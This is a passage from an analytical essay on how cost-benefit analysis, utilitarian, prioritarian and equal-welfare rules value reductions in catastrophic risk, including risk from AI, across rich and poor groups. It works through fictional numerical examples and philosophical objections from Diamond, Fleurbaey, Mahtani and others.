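| Ex post prioritarian | Depends on g, u and v; yes if bequests count for nothing | No | Only for special g, u and v | No | No |
| Transformed utilitarian | Yes | Yes if h is convex | No | Weak if h is convex | Yes if h is strictly concave and wealth is equal |
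| Transformed prioritarian | As for ex post prioritarian | Yes if h is convex | Only for special g, u and v, with linear h | Weak if h is convex | Yes if h is strictly concave and wealth is equal |

A convex function gets steeper as the total rises and a concave one gets flatter. For the transformed rules, the results in all but the last column assume that deaths are statistically independent. A count of expected deaths would satisfy equal value of risk reduction but none of the other properties.

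The prioritarian entries under wealth are conditional because wealth increases the loss from dying but lowers a person's priority. If g is curved enough, the second effect outweighs the first, at least under the ex ante rule. In the American simulation, the two effects roughly cancelled for younger people at γ = 1. At γ = 2, protecting someone in the richest fifth was worth about 0.5 to 0.7 times as much as protecting someone in the poorest fifth.

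Ex post prioritarianism gives equal value to protecting each person only by coincidence. This happens, for example, when g is logarithmic and death leaves everyone with the same fraction of their well-being, such as half in the fictional example.

Cost-benefit analysis can favour a policy that distributes risk less equally, which its entry under risk equity does not show. Adler and colleagues describe two people with equal wealth who each have a 30% chance of survival. The first policy changes their chances to 10% and 90%, and the second to 40% and 60%. Both policies have the same expected number of survivors, but the second is more equal and helps both people. When Adler and colleagues convert each change in survival chance into the sum of money that the person would consider equivalent, the totals are 687 for the first policy and 232 for the second. The first total is higher because raising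 one person's chance to 90% is equivalent to such a large sum.

Cost-benefit analysis can also fail a basic test of impartiality. If two equally rich people face different risks and a policy only swaps those risks, an impartial rule should rank the policy equal to the status quo. But one person's monetary gain will generally differ from the other's loss, because the two expect to get different use from a dollar.

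Modifying the utilitarian rule to value everyone's protection equally is hard. Adler and colleagues examine a proposal by Baker and co-authors to weight each person's expected well-being by dividing it by what that person would lose by dying. If the original weights stay fixed, the rule is no longer impartial, because the total can change when two people trade places. If the analyst recalculates the weights for every policy and assigns no value to bequests, the formula reduces to the expected number of survivors. It then gives no value to making people richer without changing their risks, a weakness it shares with counting deaths.

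### Leaving redistribution to taxes

Defenders of cost-benefit analysis know that it favours the rich, but they see safety policy as a poor way to correct inequality. They want analysts to identify the option with the largest total benefit and governments to redistribute money separately. An option passes the usual test if the people who gain could pay the people who lose enough to leave everyone better off.

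In the fictional example, the government could arrange such a payment by choosing option 1 and having each member of A pay $3,000 to a member of B. A's members would still be about $5,000 better off than under option 2, which does nothing for them. B's members would receive $3,000 instead of a risk reduction they value at $2,000. Everyone's prospects would be better than under option 2, so even someone who cared mainly about B's prospects would have reason to accept the deal. Choosing option 2 anyway would give B's members safety when they would rather have money for food, medicine or a safer house.

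This is a good argument if the payment takes place. But the test requires only that the payment be possible, and as Hammitt and Treich acknowledge, it usually doesn't happen. Without it, option 1 leaves B with a 3% risk and no compensation.

Even with the payment, 3 million people in B are expected to die. Money paid in advance gives them little time to use it, and money paid afterwards can reach only their heirs. A defender can reply that workers often accept danger for higher pay, and that a fair price for the risk is all anyone can offer before the victims are known. But members of B, unlike those workers, cannot refuse the risk from an AI system built elsewhere. Hammitt and Treich also note that no finite sum may be enough to compensate someone for certain death, so the payment looks adequate only because nobody yet knows who will die.

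If A and B are in the same country, a government can at least tax one group and pay the other, but no authority can do that across borders. The payments in the example would total $300 billion, more than all rich countries together gave in official development aid in 2023. The benefit-sharing proposals for AI could lead to some transfers, but they do not yet oblige anyone to pay. The hypothetical payment is therefore a weak justification for an option that moves risk from a rich country to a poor one.

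Governments often avoid the issue by using one average VSL for everybody. With the same value per death in A and B, the two options tie, just as they do when we count expected deaths. The practice has strong public support. According to Adler and colleagues, American officials rejected a higher VSL for airline passengers, who are richer than average, even though the passengers would have received the benefits and borne the costs. A lower value for older people in air-pollution rules also drew opposition. The lower value of life used for poor countries was one of the most disputed parts of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's second assessment report.

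Using an average VSL can still hurt the people it is meant to respect. The average in the example is about $500,000, which makes a reduction in risk of one percentage point worth $5,000 per person. If option 2 cost $4,000 per person and B had to pay, the option would pass the test but leave B worse off, because each member of B values it at only $2,000. If A paid, B would gain. Whether the average is fair to poor people therefore depends on who pays, a question Adler and colleagues leave for later research. Adler, Hammitt and Treich (2012) add, in the earlier version of *The Social Value of Mortality Risk Reduction*, that a utilitarian has no general reason to accept the average either, because people lose different amounts of well-being by dying.

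### How much to spend against extinction by AI

The economist Charles I. Jones (2025), in *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.’s existential risk?*, used the value of a statistical life to estimate what share of its income a society should spend to reduce the risk of extinction from AI. He takes the development of AI as given, whereas in an earlier paper he weighed its growth benefits against the risk of extinction. (A different Jones wrote *Beyond 'Error and Terror'*.)

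A single representative person stands for the whole population. This person divides income, y, between consumption, c, and spending on safety, x, and chooses the amounts that maximise

u(c) + [1 − δ(x)] × β × V

where δ(x) is the probability of extinction after the spending, V is the well-being of the person's remaining life and β discounts the future. At the best choice, the last dollar adds as much well-being through safety as it would through consumption. Jones rearranges this condition to give

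s / (1 − s) = η × δ × L

where s is the share of income to spend on safety, η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, and L is the value of the remaining life divided by a year's consumption. American agencies use a VSL of about $10 million, and the average American consumes about $56,000 a year, so L is about 180. With a 1% risk of extinction and η at 0.01, values that Jones considers cautious, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 0.018. The person should spend about 1.8% of income.

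The full model gives higher figures. The main case assumes that spending can remove at most half of the 1% risk, that spending a whole year's national income would remove half of that portion, and that ten years remain before the danger arrives. The best choice is then to spend 15.8% of national income every year. If the VSL is $5 million or the initial risk is 0.5%, the figure falls to 8.3%.

Jones also drew the uncertain quantities at random 10 million times. On average, the best amount to spend was 8.1% of national income, and in 65% of the runs it was at least 1%. In 33% it was nothing, because the risk was very low or spending did too little to reduce it. These results give no weight to future generations. They come from a preliminary draft, but Jones's published chapter keeps the conclusion that spending at least 1% is justified in most of the cases considered. Stanford GSB (2026),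 the business school where he works, quotes him as saying that the right amount is far larger than current spending.

The runs show how the conclusion depends on the assumptions, but the 65% isn't the probability that spending 1% is right. Jones chose the ranges himself, and nobody has measured how much a billion dollars of safety research lowers the risk of extinction. The $10 million is also a rate for trading money against small risks, and he applies it to a much larger one. Still, the argument shows that someone who cares only about people alive today can have good reason to spend heavily on safety.

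A representative person is a reasonable simplification of who would die in an extinction, but it leaves out who pays for the safeguards. Giving up 8% of income means fewer luxuries for a rich household and perhaps less food for a poor one. The simplification also leaves out catastrophes short of extinction, which the same safeguards may prevent and which would affect some groups much more than others.

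The representative person is also an average American, and the model's numbers don't apply to poorer people. In a rough calculation with Jones's utility function, assuming 40 more years at constant consumption, the life of someone who consumes half as much as the average American is worth about 70 years' consumption, compared with 180 for the average American. Below about $10,000 a year, the value becomes negative, which would imply that such a life is not worth living. Jones doesn't draw this conclusion, and most of the world's poor would reject it. He fitted the function to a single level of income, so it can't be used to compare lives in rich and poor countries.

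In the fictional example, a representative person would have a 2% risk of dying and the average of the two groups' well-being, which is 60 if they survive and 30 if they die. Either option lowers the risk to 1.5%, so the two tie at an expected well-being of 59.55. But the utilitarian rule ranks one above the other when the analyst enters each group separately.

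## Priority for those with the worst prospects

An analyst who enters each group separately can also weight the groups differently. Ex ante prioritarianism gives more weight to people with worse prospects, whether they can expect a bad life or face a high risk of losing a better one.

### Applying the weights

The analyst works out each person's expected lifetime well-being, U, applies the weighting function g to it, and adds up the results:

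W = g(U₁) + g(U₂) + … + g(Uₙ)

The fictional example again needs only one member of each group, at 80 and 39.4 under option 1 and at 79.6 and 39.6 under option 2. At γ = 1, for instance, the total is ln 80 + ln 39.4 ≈ 8.05579 for option 1 and ln 79.6 + ln 39.6 ≈ 8.05584 for option 2.

| γ | Total for option 1 | Total for option 2 | Value of protecting B, relative to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 119.4 | 119.2 | 0.50 |
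| 0.5 | 30.442 | 30.429 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 8.05579 | 8.05584 | 1.01 |
| 2 | −0.03788 | −0.03782 | 2.04 |

Totals can be compared only within a row, because each γ puts them on a different scale. The last column divides the improvement from option 2 by the improvement from option 1, each measured against taking neither option. Option 1 is still better at γ = 0.5, option 2 is slightly better at γ = 1, and at γ = 2 protecting B is worth about twice as much as protecting A.

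Someone who gives priority to the worse off can therefore still choose to protect the better-off group from death. Reducing risk by one percentage point is worth 0.4 units to a member of A and only 0.2 to a member of B, so B comes first only if its weight is at least double A's. B's weight reaches that level at a γ of about 0.99. If the government were instead distributing a benefit that raised any recipient's expected well-being by the same amount, any γ above zero would favour B.

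The threshold would be lower if the people in B were younger, because someone who dies young has had less of a life. If death left a member of B at 10 units instead of 20, the loss would be 30 units, and a γ of about 0.4 would be enough to favour option 2.

### Extra weight for people already in danger

A person's prospect can be poor because the life is bad or because the risk is high, and the formula gives weight to both. In the example, death costs everyone half of their lifetime well-being, so a person with a risk r and a well-being of u with survival has U = u × (1 − r/2). The weight on a small gain in expected well-being is then

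U^(−γ) = u^(−γ) × (1 − r/2)^(−γ)

The first factor depends on how good the person's life is, and the second on how much danger the person is in. At γ = 1, the first factor makes B's weight twice A's, and the second raises it by a further 1%, since 0.995 / 0.985 ≈ 1.01. B's smaller loss from dying exactly cancels the doubling, so option 2 wins by only the remaining 1%. If both groups had started with the same risk, the options would have tied.

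Danger has little effect here because the risks are small. Suppose two people would each have a well-being of 40 if they survived and 20 if they died, but one faces a 3% risk of death and the other a 50% risk. Their expected well-being is 39.4 and 30, so the person in greater danger gets about 1.3 times the other's weight at γ = 1 and 1.7 times at γ = 2. This extra weight is separate from the dead-anyway effect, which concerns willingness to pay.

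The weight given to danger also depends on whether the analyst measures well-being over whole lives or only in the future. If members of A faced a 60% risk, their expected lifetime well-being would be 56, still well above B's 39.4, so B would keep its priority. If the analyst counted only future well-being, a member of A would expect 0.4 × 40 = 16 units and a member of B 0.97 × 20 = 19.4, so priority would go to A.

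The rule is fairly easy to apply because its only input is an exposure profile. The analyst doesn't need to know whether people would die separately or all at once, since the rule includes no catastrophe aversion.

### Why equal chances might matter

Adler and Sanchirico (2006), in *Inequality and Uncertainty*, ask how someone who cares about inequality should judge a new technology that benefits most people and kills a few, as cars and vaccines do. Some people will die while others benefit even if everyone has the same chance of being killed, although equal chances might seem better than unequal ones.

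They illustrate the disagreement with two people, Janet and John, who start out equally well off. The first policy gives each of them 400 units of well-being. The second gives 900 units to one of them, chosen at random with equal odds, and nothing to the other. The second policy gives them equal prospects, and better ones than the first, since each has an expected 450 units. But it always leaves one person 900 units ahead, so a decision-maker who judges by outcomes and cares enough about equality would choose the first policy, even though Janet and John would both prefer the second.

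The best-known argument for judging by prospects comes from the economist Peter Diamond. Diamond (1967), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, considered a benefit that only one of two people can have. Suppose an official can give it to Ann outright or toss a coin between her and Bob, and whoever gets it ends up with a welfare level of 80 and the other with 40. Both policies leave one person at 80 and one at 40, so an impartial rule that looks only at the outcome must rank them equally. Diamond thought the coin toss better because it gives Bob "a fair shake".

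Ex ante prioritarianism supports his view. At γ = 1, giving Ann the benefit scores ln 80 + ln 40 ≈ 8.07, while tossing the coin gives each person an expected well-being of 60 and scores 2 × ln 60 ≈ 8.19. The coin would still score higher if tossing it lowered each person's expected well-being by 3 units.

The same reasoning could support drawing lots for a scarce safeguard, such as the first doses of a vaccine against an engineered pathogen, if the people who need it are otherwise in the same position. It doesn't support a coin toss between options 1 and 2, which would score below option 2 at γ = 1 because A's prospects start out better and would stay better with an equal chance of protection.

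Adler and Sanchirico, following the philosopher John Broome, object that equal prospects and fair treatment coincide only by accident. Suppose the official could give the benefit to the shorter person, who is plainly Ann, or to whichever person turns out to have less Jewish ancestry, which nobody has looked into yet. The second policy gives Ann and Bob equal prospects, but it is no fairer than the first and arguably much worse. Not knowing who will benefit therefore doesn't make a procedure fair. A defender can reply that equal chances are only part of fairness, but the formula includes no other part.

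Diamond's judgement can also be explained by counting a fair chance as part of Bob's well-being. If having had that chance matters, losing after a toss is less bad for him than losing without one, so his well-being after a lost toss should be a little higher than 40. Fleurbaey (2009), in *Assessing risky social situations*, points out that Diamond's criticism no longer applies to rules that judge by outcomes once the figures are adjusted in this way. I think the coin example is good evidence that chances matter, but weaker evidence for averaging first and weighting afterwards.

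A separate argument for ex ante prioritarianism is that it respects each person's own prospect. Suppose Alice can have a well-being of 40 for certain or take an even chance of 61 or 20, and the choice affects nobody else. The rule ranks the gamble higher because her expected well-being is then 40.5. It applies its priority weights only after averaging each person's possible outcomes, so the weights affect the choice only when people's interests conflict. The forum post *Ex ante prioritarianism and negative-leaning utilitarianism do not override individual interests* defends the rule on this ground. More generally, the rule satisfies the ex ante Pareto principle in any single choice, so it never selects an option if another would give everyone a better prospect.

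This can be turned into an argument from agreement. People who cared only about their own well-being would consent to any policy that improved everyone's prospects, and a weighted sum of their expectations could settle cases where they disagreed. Adler and Sanchirico doubt that this works. John Rawls and T. M. Scanlon, the best-known philosophers to base morality on agreement, don't think well-being is all that matters. They also use the agreement once, to choose general principles, whereas an official would apply the ex ante rule to each decision.

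The rule also has a formal basis. In 2010, Grant, Kajii, Polak and Safra started from Harsanyi's thought experiment and derived a formula of this kind from a set of axioms, according to *Ex post approaches to prioritarianism and sufficientarianism* (Adler, Bossert and colleagues, 2025).

### A gamble that ranks above all its results

Oddly, the rule ranks the coin toss for Ann and Bob above both of its possible outcomes. The toss scores 8.19, but either outcome leaves one person at 80 and the other at 40, which scores 8.07.

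Fleurbaey describes a case in which judging by prospects is harder to accept. A change in the climate will either help the far north and south and harm the tropics, or do the reverse. Both results are much worse overall than no change, but nobody's expected well-being falls, because everyone may gain or lose, so the change is harmless by that standard.

With slightly different numbers, the rule even recommends the change. Suppose two regions of equal size are both at 60, and the change would move one to 101 and the other to 20, with each region equally likely to be the one that gains. Everyone's expected well-being rises to 60.5, so at γ = 1 the score rises from 8.19 to 8.21. But either outcome would score only ln 101 + ln 20 ≈ 7.61. An AI system that was sure to enrich one region and ruin the other would pass the test in the same way, as long as nobody knew in advance which region would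 gain.

Fleurbaey asks us to imagine an adviser who shares the decision-maker's values and already knows what will happen. This adviser would recommend against the change in either case. The decision-maker can work that out in advance, so it's strange to make the change merely because the adviser hasn't spoken yet.

Diamond answered that society, unlike an individual, has a reason to care about how a choice is made as well as its result. This is reasonable for Ann and Bob, since one of them had to lose and the coin decided fairly which. It is less convincing for the two regions, where doing nothing would have spared both. The defender's better reply is that the gamble slightly improves everyone's prospects there, and that refusing it means overruling all of them. By a theorem of Harsanyi's, any impartial rule that gives weight to distribution must face this conflict.

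### Changing one's mind after the draw

Suppose the official tosses the coin and Ann wins. Ann now has 80 for certain and Bob has 40, just as if the official had given Ann the benefit outright. The rule ranks a toss above that outcome, so under the rule the official should toss again, and the same is true after every toss.

Adler and Sanchirico show how wasteful this can become. In their example, the winner gets 100 units, less one for each further toss, and the decision-maker ranks distributions by the total minus half the gap between the two people. The decision-maker compares one more toss with stopping each time, and keeps tossing until only 2 units are left. A prioritarian would stop sooner. If Ann and Bob both start at 40, the prize is 40 units and γ = 1, a prioritarian would toss 27 more times, shrinking the prize to 13.

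The same reversal affects compensation. Before anyone knows which of the two regions will lose, both have the same prospect, so a costly scheme to compensate the loser only lowers everyone's expected well-being. Under the rule, a government should reject the scheme and even make a binding promise not to pay. After the change, one region is at 101 and the other at 20, and under the same rule the government should pay if the cost isn't too high. It would then regret its promise, even though it had foreseen everything that happened.

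The economist Mark Machina replied to this kind of objection with the story of a mother who has one treat and two children. She tosses a coin for it, and when the loser asks for another toss, she answers that he has already had his chance. On this view, Bob's position after losing a fair toss differs from what it would have been with no toss. The official can consistently stop after one toss because past chances still count. Fleurbaey credits Epstein and Segal with a similar reply, in which the decision-maker calculates expected well-being at one relevant time and lets later choices depend on what has happened since.

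This works for a coin toss, because it's clear when the chances were equal. Gustafsson (2021), in *Ex-Ante Prioritarianism Violates Sequential Ex-Ante Pareto*, argues that in general there is no good way to pick the time, and that this causes problems for the rule. In his example, a coin toss is followed by a choice between an equal result, say 40 each for Alice and Bob, and an unequal one that puts one of them at 61 and the other at 20. The coin determines who would be at 61.

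Once the coin has landed, nothing is uncertain, and at γ = 1 the rule selects the equal result, which scores 7.38 to the unequal result's 7.11. But before the toss, a plan to choose the unequal result however the coin lands would give Alice and Bob each an expected 40.5, a better prospect than they get from following the rule step by step. So the rule respects everyone's prospects in each single choice but can fail to do so over a sequence of choices.

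Judging every plan from the time before the toss would solve the problem in this example. Gustafsson objects that this starting point is arbitrary, since one could have chosen an earlier one. If each decision-maker judged plans from the time of their own first choice, two people choosing at different times could still jointly produce the worse plan. Judging from the beginning of time would give everyone the same starting point, but some people might never have existed, and it is unclear what their expected well-being was then.

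I think Machina's reply suits prizes much better than dangers. It is fine to tell a child that he has had his chance at a treat, but hardly anyone would say the same to a person who is about to die. Suppose that a pathogen was equally likely to reach either of two countries and has now reached one of them. A government that judged strictly by people's prospects before the pathogen arrived would give those in the affected country no priority for their bad luck, because they had the same chance of escaping as everyone else. Most of us would think that they need help more than before.

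### How a prospect depends on a description

The formula assumes that each person has one prospect at a given time. Mahtani argues in *The ex ante pareto principle* (2017) that a person's prospect can depend on how we describe the person, and develops the point in *Frege's Puzzle and the Ex Ante Pareto Principle*.

Her example is a doctor who has one dose of a medicine for two patients, Alice and Belinda. Their surnames are Smith and Jones, but the doctor doesn't know which surname is whose, only that Ms Smith has arrived and Ms Jones is late. A full dose gives a patient 10 units of well-being, half a dose gives 4 and no dose gives 0. If the doctor gives the full dose to whoever arrives first, Alice and Belinda can each expect 5 units, which is better for both than the 4 they would get from half a dose. But the same policy is certain to give Ms Smith 10 and Ms Jones 0.

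The ex ante Pareto principle thus favours the full dose under one pair of names and does not rank the options under the other. Ex ante prioritarianism reverses its ranking when the names change. At γ = 0.5, we can score each option by adding square roots. Splitting the dose scores 4, while the full dose scores 2 × √5 ≈ 4.47 under the names Alice and Belinda but √10 ≈ 3.16 under Ms Smith and Ms Jones.

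Any uncertainty about who is who allows people to be described in new ways, so the problem can arise without a mix-up over names. Suppose that a sealed register assigns everyone in A and B a number at random. The government knows that "number 1" is one of the 200 million people, but not which one, so number 1's expected well-being is the average across both groups. That average is 59.7 under option 1 and 59.6 under option 2, and it is the same for every other number. Everyone described by number therefore has a better prospect under option 1, which ranks higher at any γ. When the same people are described as members of A or B, option 2 is clearly better at γ = 2.

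How the analyst describes people can also shift the ranking in the opposite direction. If they refer to people as "the one who will end up worst off", "the one who will end up second worst off" and so on, and can predict how many will die, each person's prospect is the same as their outcome. The ex ante rule then gives the same answer as an ex post rule.

Mahtani argues that we cannot avoid a moral choice by replacing the seemingly artificial numbers in a sealed register with descriptions of the characteristics that matter, because we must first decide which characteristics matter. The principle was supposed to follow from concern for each person without any such choice. She considers two repairs. The first counts an option as better for everyone if it is better for everyone under at least one suitable set of descriptions, but this turns the principle into the utilitarian rule in almost every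 realistic case. She prefers the second, which requires the option to be better for everyone under every suitable set. The principle then applies much less often, mainly when everyone is in the same position.

Bovens (2024), in *The Reflection Principle and the Ex-Ante Pareto Principle*, objects that the stricter version would rule out lotteries as a fair way to allocate things. In Diamond's coin case, Ann and Bob have equal prospects before the toss, but "the winner" and "the loser" don't, so the coin no longer has an advantage under every description. A prioritarian who adopted the stricter version would lose the case that first made judging by prospects attractive.

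Gustafsson and Kacper Kowalczyk defend the original principle in *Ex Ante Pareto and the Opaque-Identity Puzzle* (2025). They argue that it can be completed satisfactorily, in a way that resembles a standard solution to a similar puzzle in the logic of knowledge. Even if it couldn't, they argue, the damage to welfare economics would be limited.

I think analysts filling in an exposure profile should accept that the choice of groups is partly a moral one and defend it openly. Country, income and age are reasonable categories because they are connected to how people's lives go and to what a safeguard can change, but they still leave the analyst many choices. If 3% of the people in B had a hidden condition that would make the catastrophe fatal for them, an analyst who knew only the average would put everyone in B at 39.4. An analyst who listed people with the condition as a separate group would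 put them at 20 and give them almost four times as much weight at γ = 2, even if nobody could yet identify them.

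## Priority for those who end up worst off

An analyst who judges ex post doesn't have to decide whether to list the people with the hidden condition separately, because 3 million people in B die at 20 either way. A prioritarian who looks at outcomes gives their well-being extra weight because they end up so badly off, whether or not anyone could have predicted it.

### Weighting each possible outcome

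The simplest rule of this kind applies g before averaging over the possible outcomes. With two outcomes, whose probabilities are p₁ and p₂, the formula is

W = p₁ × [sum of g(u) in outcome 1] + p₂ × [sum of g(u) in outcome 2]

This is additive ex post prioritarianism. The fictional example has a huge number of possible outcomes, but the analyst can calculate person by person, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. Someone who dies with probability r, and whose well-being is u if they survive and v if they die, contributes (1 − r) × g(u) + r × g(v).

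Lowering the risk by one percentage point is therefore worth 0.01 × [g(80) − g(40)] for a member of A and 0.01 × [g(40) − g(20)] for a member of B. At γ = 1, both values equal 0.01 × ln 2 because death halves everyone's lifetime well-being, so the two options tie. In general, protecting B is worth 2^(γ−1) times as much as protecting A. Option 1 is better when γ is below 1, and option 2 is better when γ is above 1.

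The ex ante rule put option 2 slightly ahead at γ = 1, because B's higher risk made its members' prospects a little worse. The additive rule gives no extra weight to people at higher risk, so lowering one person's risk from 50% to 49% is worth the same as lowering an otherwise identical person's from 3% to 2%. Anyone who believes that people at high risk have a stronger claim to help will see this as a fault. A defender of the rule can answer that both measures prevent the same expected number of equally bad deaths.

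### The equal-welfare equivalent

The economists Serge-Christophe Kolm and Anthony Atkinson developed a way to express the value of an unequal distribution as a level of well-being. The equal-welfare equivalent, e, is the level that would be exactly as good as the actual distribution if everyone had it. To find it, take the average of g(u) and then undo g:

e = g⁻¹([g(u₁) + … + g(uₙ)] / n)

The function g⁻¹ is the inverse of g and turns a weighted value back into a level of well-being. At γ = 0, e is the average. At γ = 1, for two people, e is the square root of the product of their levels. A person at 80 and a person at 40 have an average of 60, but their equal-welfare equivalent is √(80 × 40) ≈ 56.6. Someone with γ = 1 would give up about 3.4 units of average well-being to make the two people equal.

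Fleurbaey proposes calculating e for every possible outcome and ranking options by the expected value of e. We call this the equal-welfare rule. If deaths in the fictional example are independent of one another, the rule gives the following figures.

| γ | Expected e under option 1 | Expected e under option 2 | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59.70 | 59.60 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 57.86 | 57.80 | 1 |
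| 1 | 55.98 | 55.98 | Tie |
| 2 | 52.29 | 52.46 | 2 |

The ranking is the same as under the additive rule because the final distribution is nearly certain. With a 3% risk, the number of deaths in B would almost always be within a few thousand of 3 million. Every likely outcome therefore has almost the same e, and averaging over outcomes changes nothing. Since e rises whenever the sum of g(u) rises, both rules put the same option first. They can disagree when the distribution is uncertain, for instance when a disaster might kill everyone in a region at once.

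### A gamble that everyone would accept

Ann and Bob can have 60 each for sure, or they can toss a coin that will put one of them at 100 and the other at 25. Each expects 62.5 from the toss, so it is better by the ex ante Pareto principle. But the final distribution is the same whichever way the coin lands, and at γ = 1 its equal-welfare equivalent is √(100 × 25) = 50, well below 60. The additive rule also ranks the toss lower, with a score of ln 100 + ln 25 ≈ 7.82 against 2 × ln 60 ≈ 8.19 for the sure thing. The toss ranks lower for any γ above about 0.2.

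A developer could face this choice with an AI system that will draw most of an industry to one of two equally large countries. Without the system, both countries stay at 60. If the developer releases it, one will rise to 100 and the other will fall to 25, and nobody can tell which. Under either ex post rule, the developer should hold the system back, even though releasing it would improve both countries' prospects.

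The conflict arises only if the chances are fairly even. A country with less than a 47% chance of winning would expect less than 60 and would object to the release, so the Pareto principle would no longer support it. Countries with most of the computing power and the strongest firms are more likely to win, so agreement of this kind may be rare.

Compensation can make the release acceptable. If a binding agreement takes 35 units from the winner and gives 32 to the loser, they end up at 65 and 57. The equal-welfare equivalent is about 60.9, which is better than no release. Under the ex post rules, the agreement is better both before and after the winner is known, even though it lowers everyone's expected well-being from 62.5 to 61. These rules therefore avoid the reversal over compensation that is a problem for ex ante prioritarianism.

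Fleurbaey finds a similar disagreement over insurance. In his example, people with a low risk of misfortune are much poorer than people with a high risk, and the government is considering full compulsory insurance at one price for all. The scheme would worsen the prospects of the low-risk poor, who would pay more than their own risk justifies. Their prospects are already the worst, so an ex ante egalitarian rejects the scheme. But the low-risk poor lose only if they avoid misfortune. Those who suffer it gain, and without insurance they would end up worse off than anyone else. A decision-maker who judges by outcomes and cares enough about inequality therefore approves the scheme.

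### Harsanyi's theorem

The clash over Ann and Bob's toss follows from a theorem that Harsanyi proved in 1955. Fleurbaey and Zuber (2016), in *Fair management of social risk*, set out its three premises. Each person ranks prospects by expected utility, where utility is a number that represents the person's preferences between gambles. Society assigns its own number to each possible outcome and ranks options by the expected value of that number. Whenever everyone prefers one option to another, so does society, which is the ex ante Pareto principle. Together, these premises imply that society's number for an outcome must be a weighted sum of individual utilities, plus a constant. If the weights are equal and utility measures well-being, this is the utilitarian rule.

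The coin toss shows why, if we also assume that society is impartial and is indifferent between two options when each person's prospects are equally good under both. The toss gives Ann and Bob an expected 62.5 each, so society must rank it equal to 62.5 each for sure. The value of the toss is the average of the values of its two outcomes, and an impartial society values those outcomes equally because they differ only in who is at 100. One person at 100 and another at 25 must therefore be exactly as good as two people at 62.5, so inequality does not affect the ranking.

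Harsanyi regarded the theorem as an argument for utilitarianism. The economist Amartya Sen objected that numbers inferred from choices between gambles may not measure well-being, in which case adding them up isn't utilitarian. Fleurbaey and Zuber see another problem when utility depends on income. If everyone has the same utility function, the theorem ties society's aversion to unequal incomes to people's aversion to risk, with no obvious reason for the two to match. If people have different utility functions, moving money from a richer person to a poorer one can lower the sum of utilities.

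Anyone who wants to give priority to the worse off must give up one of the premises. Ex ante prioritarians keep the Pareto principle and stop ranking options by an expected social value. Supporters of the additive and equal-welfare rules keep ranking by expected social value and give up the Pareto principle, but the additive rule departs further from what people want for themselves. In the earlier example, Alice could have 40 for certain or an even chance of 61 or 20, with nobody else affected. Her expected well-being from the gamble is 40.5, but at γ = 1 the additive rule treats the gamble as equivalent to a sure 34.9 and ranks it below the sure 40. If Alice is the only person counted, the equal-welfare rule ranks the gamble higher, because e is then her own well-being.

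### Fleurbaey's argument for the equal-welfare rule

Fleurbaey (2010) asks how much of the Pareto principle is compatible with a concern for inequality. He keeps the principle only when there is no risk or when everyone is certain to share the same fate. In the second case, the whole population is like one person taking a gamble, so inequality gives no reason to interfere. He combines this restricted principle with dominance, which holds that an option is better if its result is better however the risk turns out.

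These principles determine the form of the rule. In Ann and Bob's toss, with γ = 1, 100 and 25 is exactly as good as 50 each whichever way the coin lands, so by dominance the toss is as good as 50 each for sure. In a more complicated gamble, we can replace each outcome with an equally good one in which everyone has the same well-being. Everyone shares the same fate in the resulting gamble, so its value is their common expected well-being, which is the expected value of e.

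The table compares the rules for any γ above zero, with the utilitarian rule for reference.

| Rule | Dominance | Pareto when all share the same fate | Full ex ante Pareto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ex ante prioritarian | No | Yes | Yes |
| Additive ex post prioritarian | Yes | No | No |
| Equal-welfare | Yes | Yes | No |

The utilitarian rule also has the required form, with e equal to the average, so the argument gives no reason to care about inequality. People who already care about it can use the argument to decide how to deal with risk.

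Fleurbaey also identifies versions of the rule that respect people's prospects more often, by weighting people by rank instead of applying a curved g. For two people, e could be two thirds of the lower level plus one third of the higher one, which again gives 50 for a person at 100 and another at 25. Such a rule agrees with everyone's expected well-being whenever the order from worst off to best off is the same in every possible outcome. If Ann is at 80 and Bob faces Alice's choice, Bob will be below Ann whatever happens, and the rank-weighted rule ranks the gamble higher, with an expected e of 53.7 against 53.3 for the sure 40. The version with g at γ = 1 ranks the sure 40 higher.

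### Deciding as if fully informed

Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2012), in *Decide as You Would with Full Information!*, argue against the ex ante Pareto principle using the case of two ten-year-olds, Adam and Bill, who will soon go blind unless a stranger, Teresa, gives them one of two medicines. The first would leave both boys considerably impaired, with a utility of 0.8 each. The second would leave one boy with excellent sight, at a utility of 1, and the other severely impaired, at 0.65. Each boy is equally likely to get either result, so his expected utility from the second medicine is 0.825.

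If Teresa knew which of Adam and Bill would be the one to keep his sight, she would choose the equal medicine for the other's sake. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve argue that she should therefore choose it even without knowing. Their principle is that someone who would rightly rank two options the same way in every possible state of the world should rank them that way before knowing which state is the actual one. They extend it to cases where one option would never be worse and might be better, and to cases where the decision-maker would always be indifferent.

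Teresa might defend the risky medicine by telling each boy that it was the best she could do for him, given what she knew. Each boy's guardian, knowing no more than she does, would have agreed. The reply is that this agreement depends on ignorance. If Teresa knew that the risky medicine would favour Adam, she couldn't justify it to Bill by pointing out that his guardian had not been told. Nor could she justify it if she hadn't bothered to find out when she could have done so without any sacrifice. In the original case she cannot find out, but she can work out that fully informed guardians would disagree, and that she would side with the guardian of the boy who would do worse.

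The argument depends heavily on the step about certainty, where Teresa must think that 0.8 each is better than 1 and 0.65 when she knows who gets what. At γ = 1, the equal-welfare equivalent of the unequal result is √0.65 ≈ 0.806, so a prioritarian with that γ would choose the risky medicine even with full information. On this scale, the example requires a γ of about 1.3 or more. Other numbers would produce the conflict at a lower γ, so this doesn't weaken the principle, but a decision-maker who gives only modest priority to the worse off will face the conflict less often.

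The principle also doesn't apply when the fully informed choice would differ between states of the world. If only Adam needed treatment, Teresa would want the risky medicine in one state and the safe one in the other, so she could not know which choice full information would support. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve accept that she may then go by his expected well-being. The argument counts against the full Pareto principle but doesn't support the additive rule's treatment of Alice.

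It also doesn't exclude a concern for equal chances, like Diamond's in his coin case. Teresa can count the losing boy's fair chance as part of the outcome and still make the comparison before she knows who will lose. In *Accounting for ex ante fairness in ex post welfare assessment*, Bardier, Fleurbaey and Zuber (2022) take up the separate question of how much that chance is worth.

### Overriding what everyone wants

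Adam and Bill are children. If they were adults who knew the odds and wanted the risky medicine, Teresa's refusal to give it would look paternalistic, because she would be protecting each of them from a gamble he had good reason to take.

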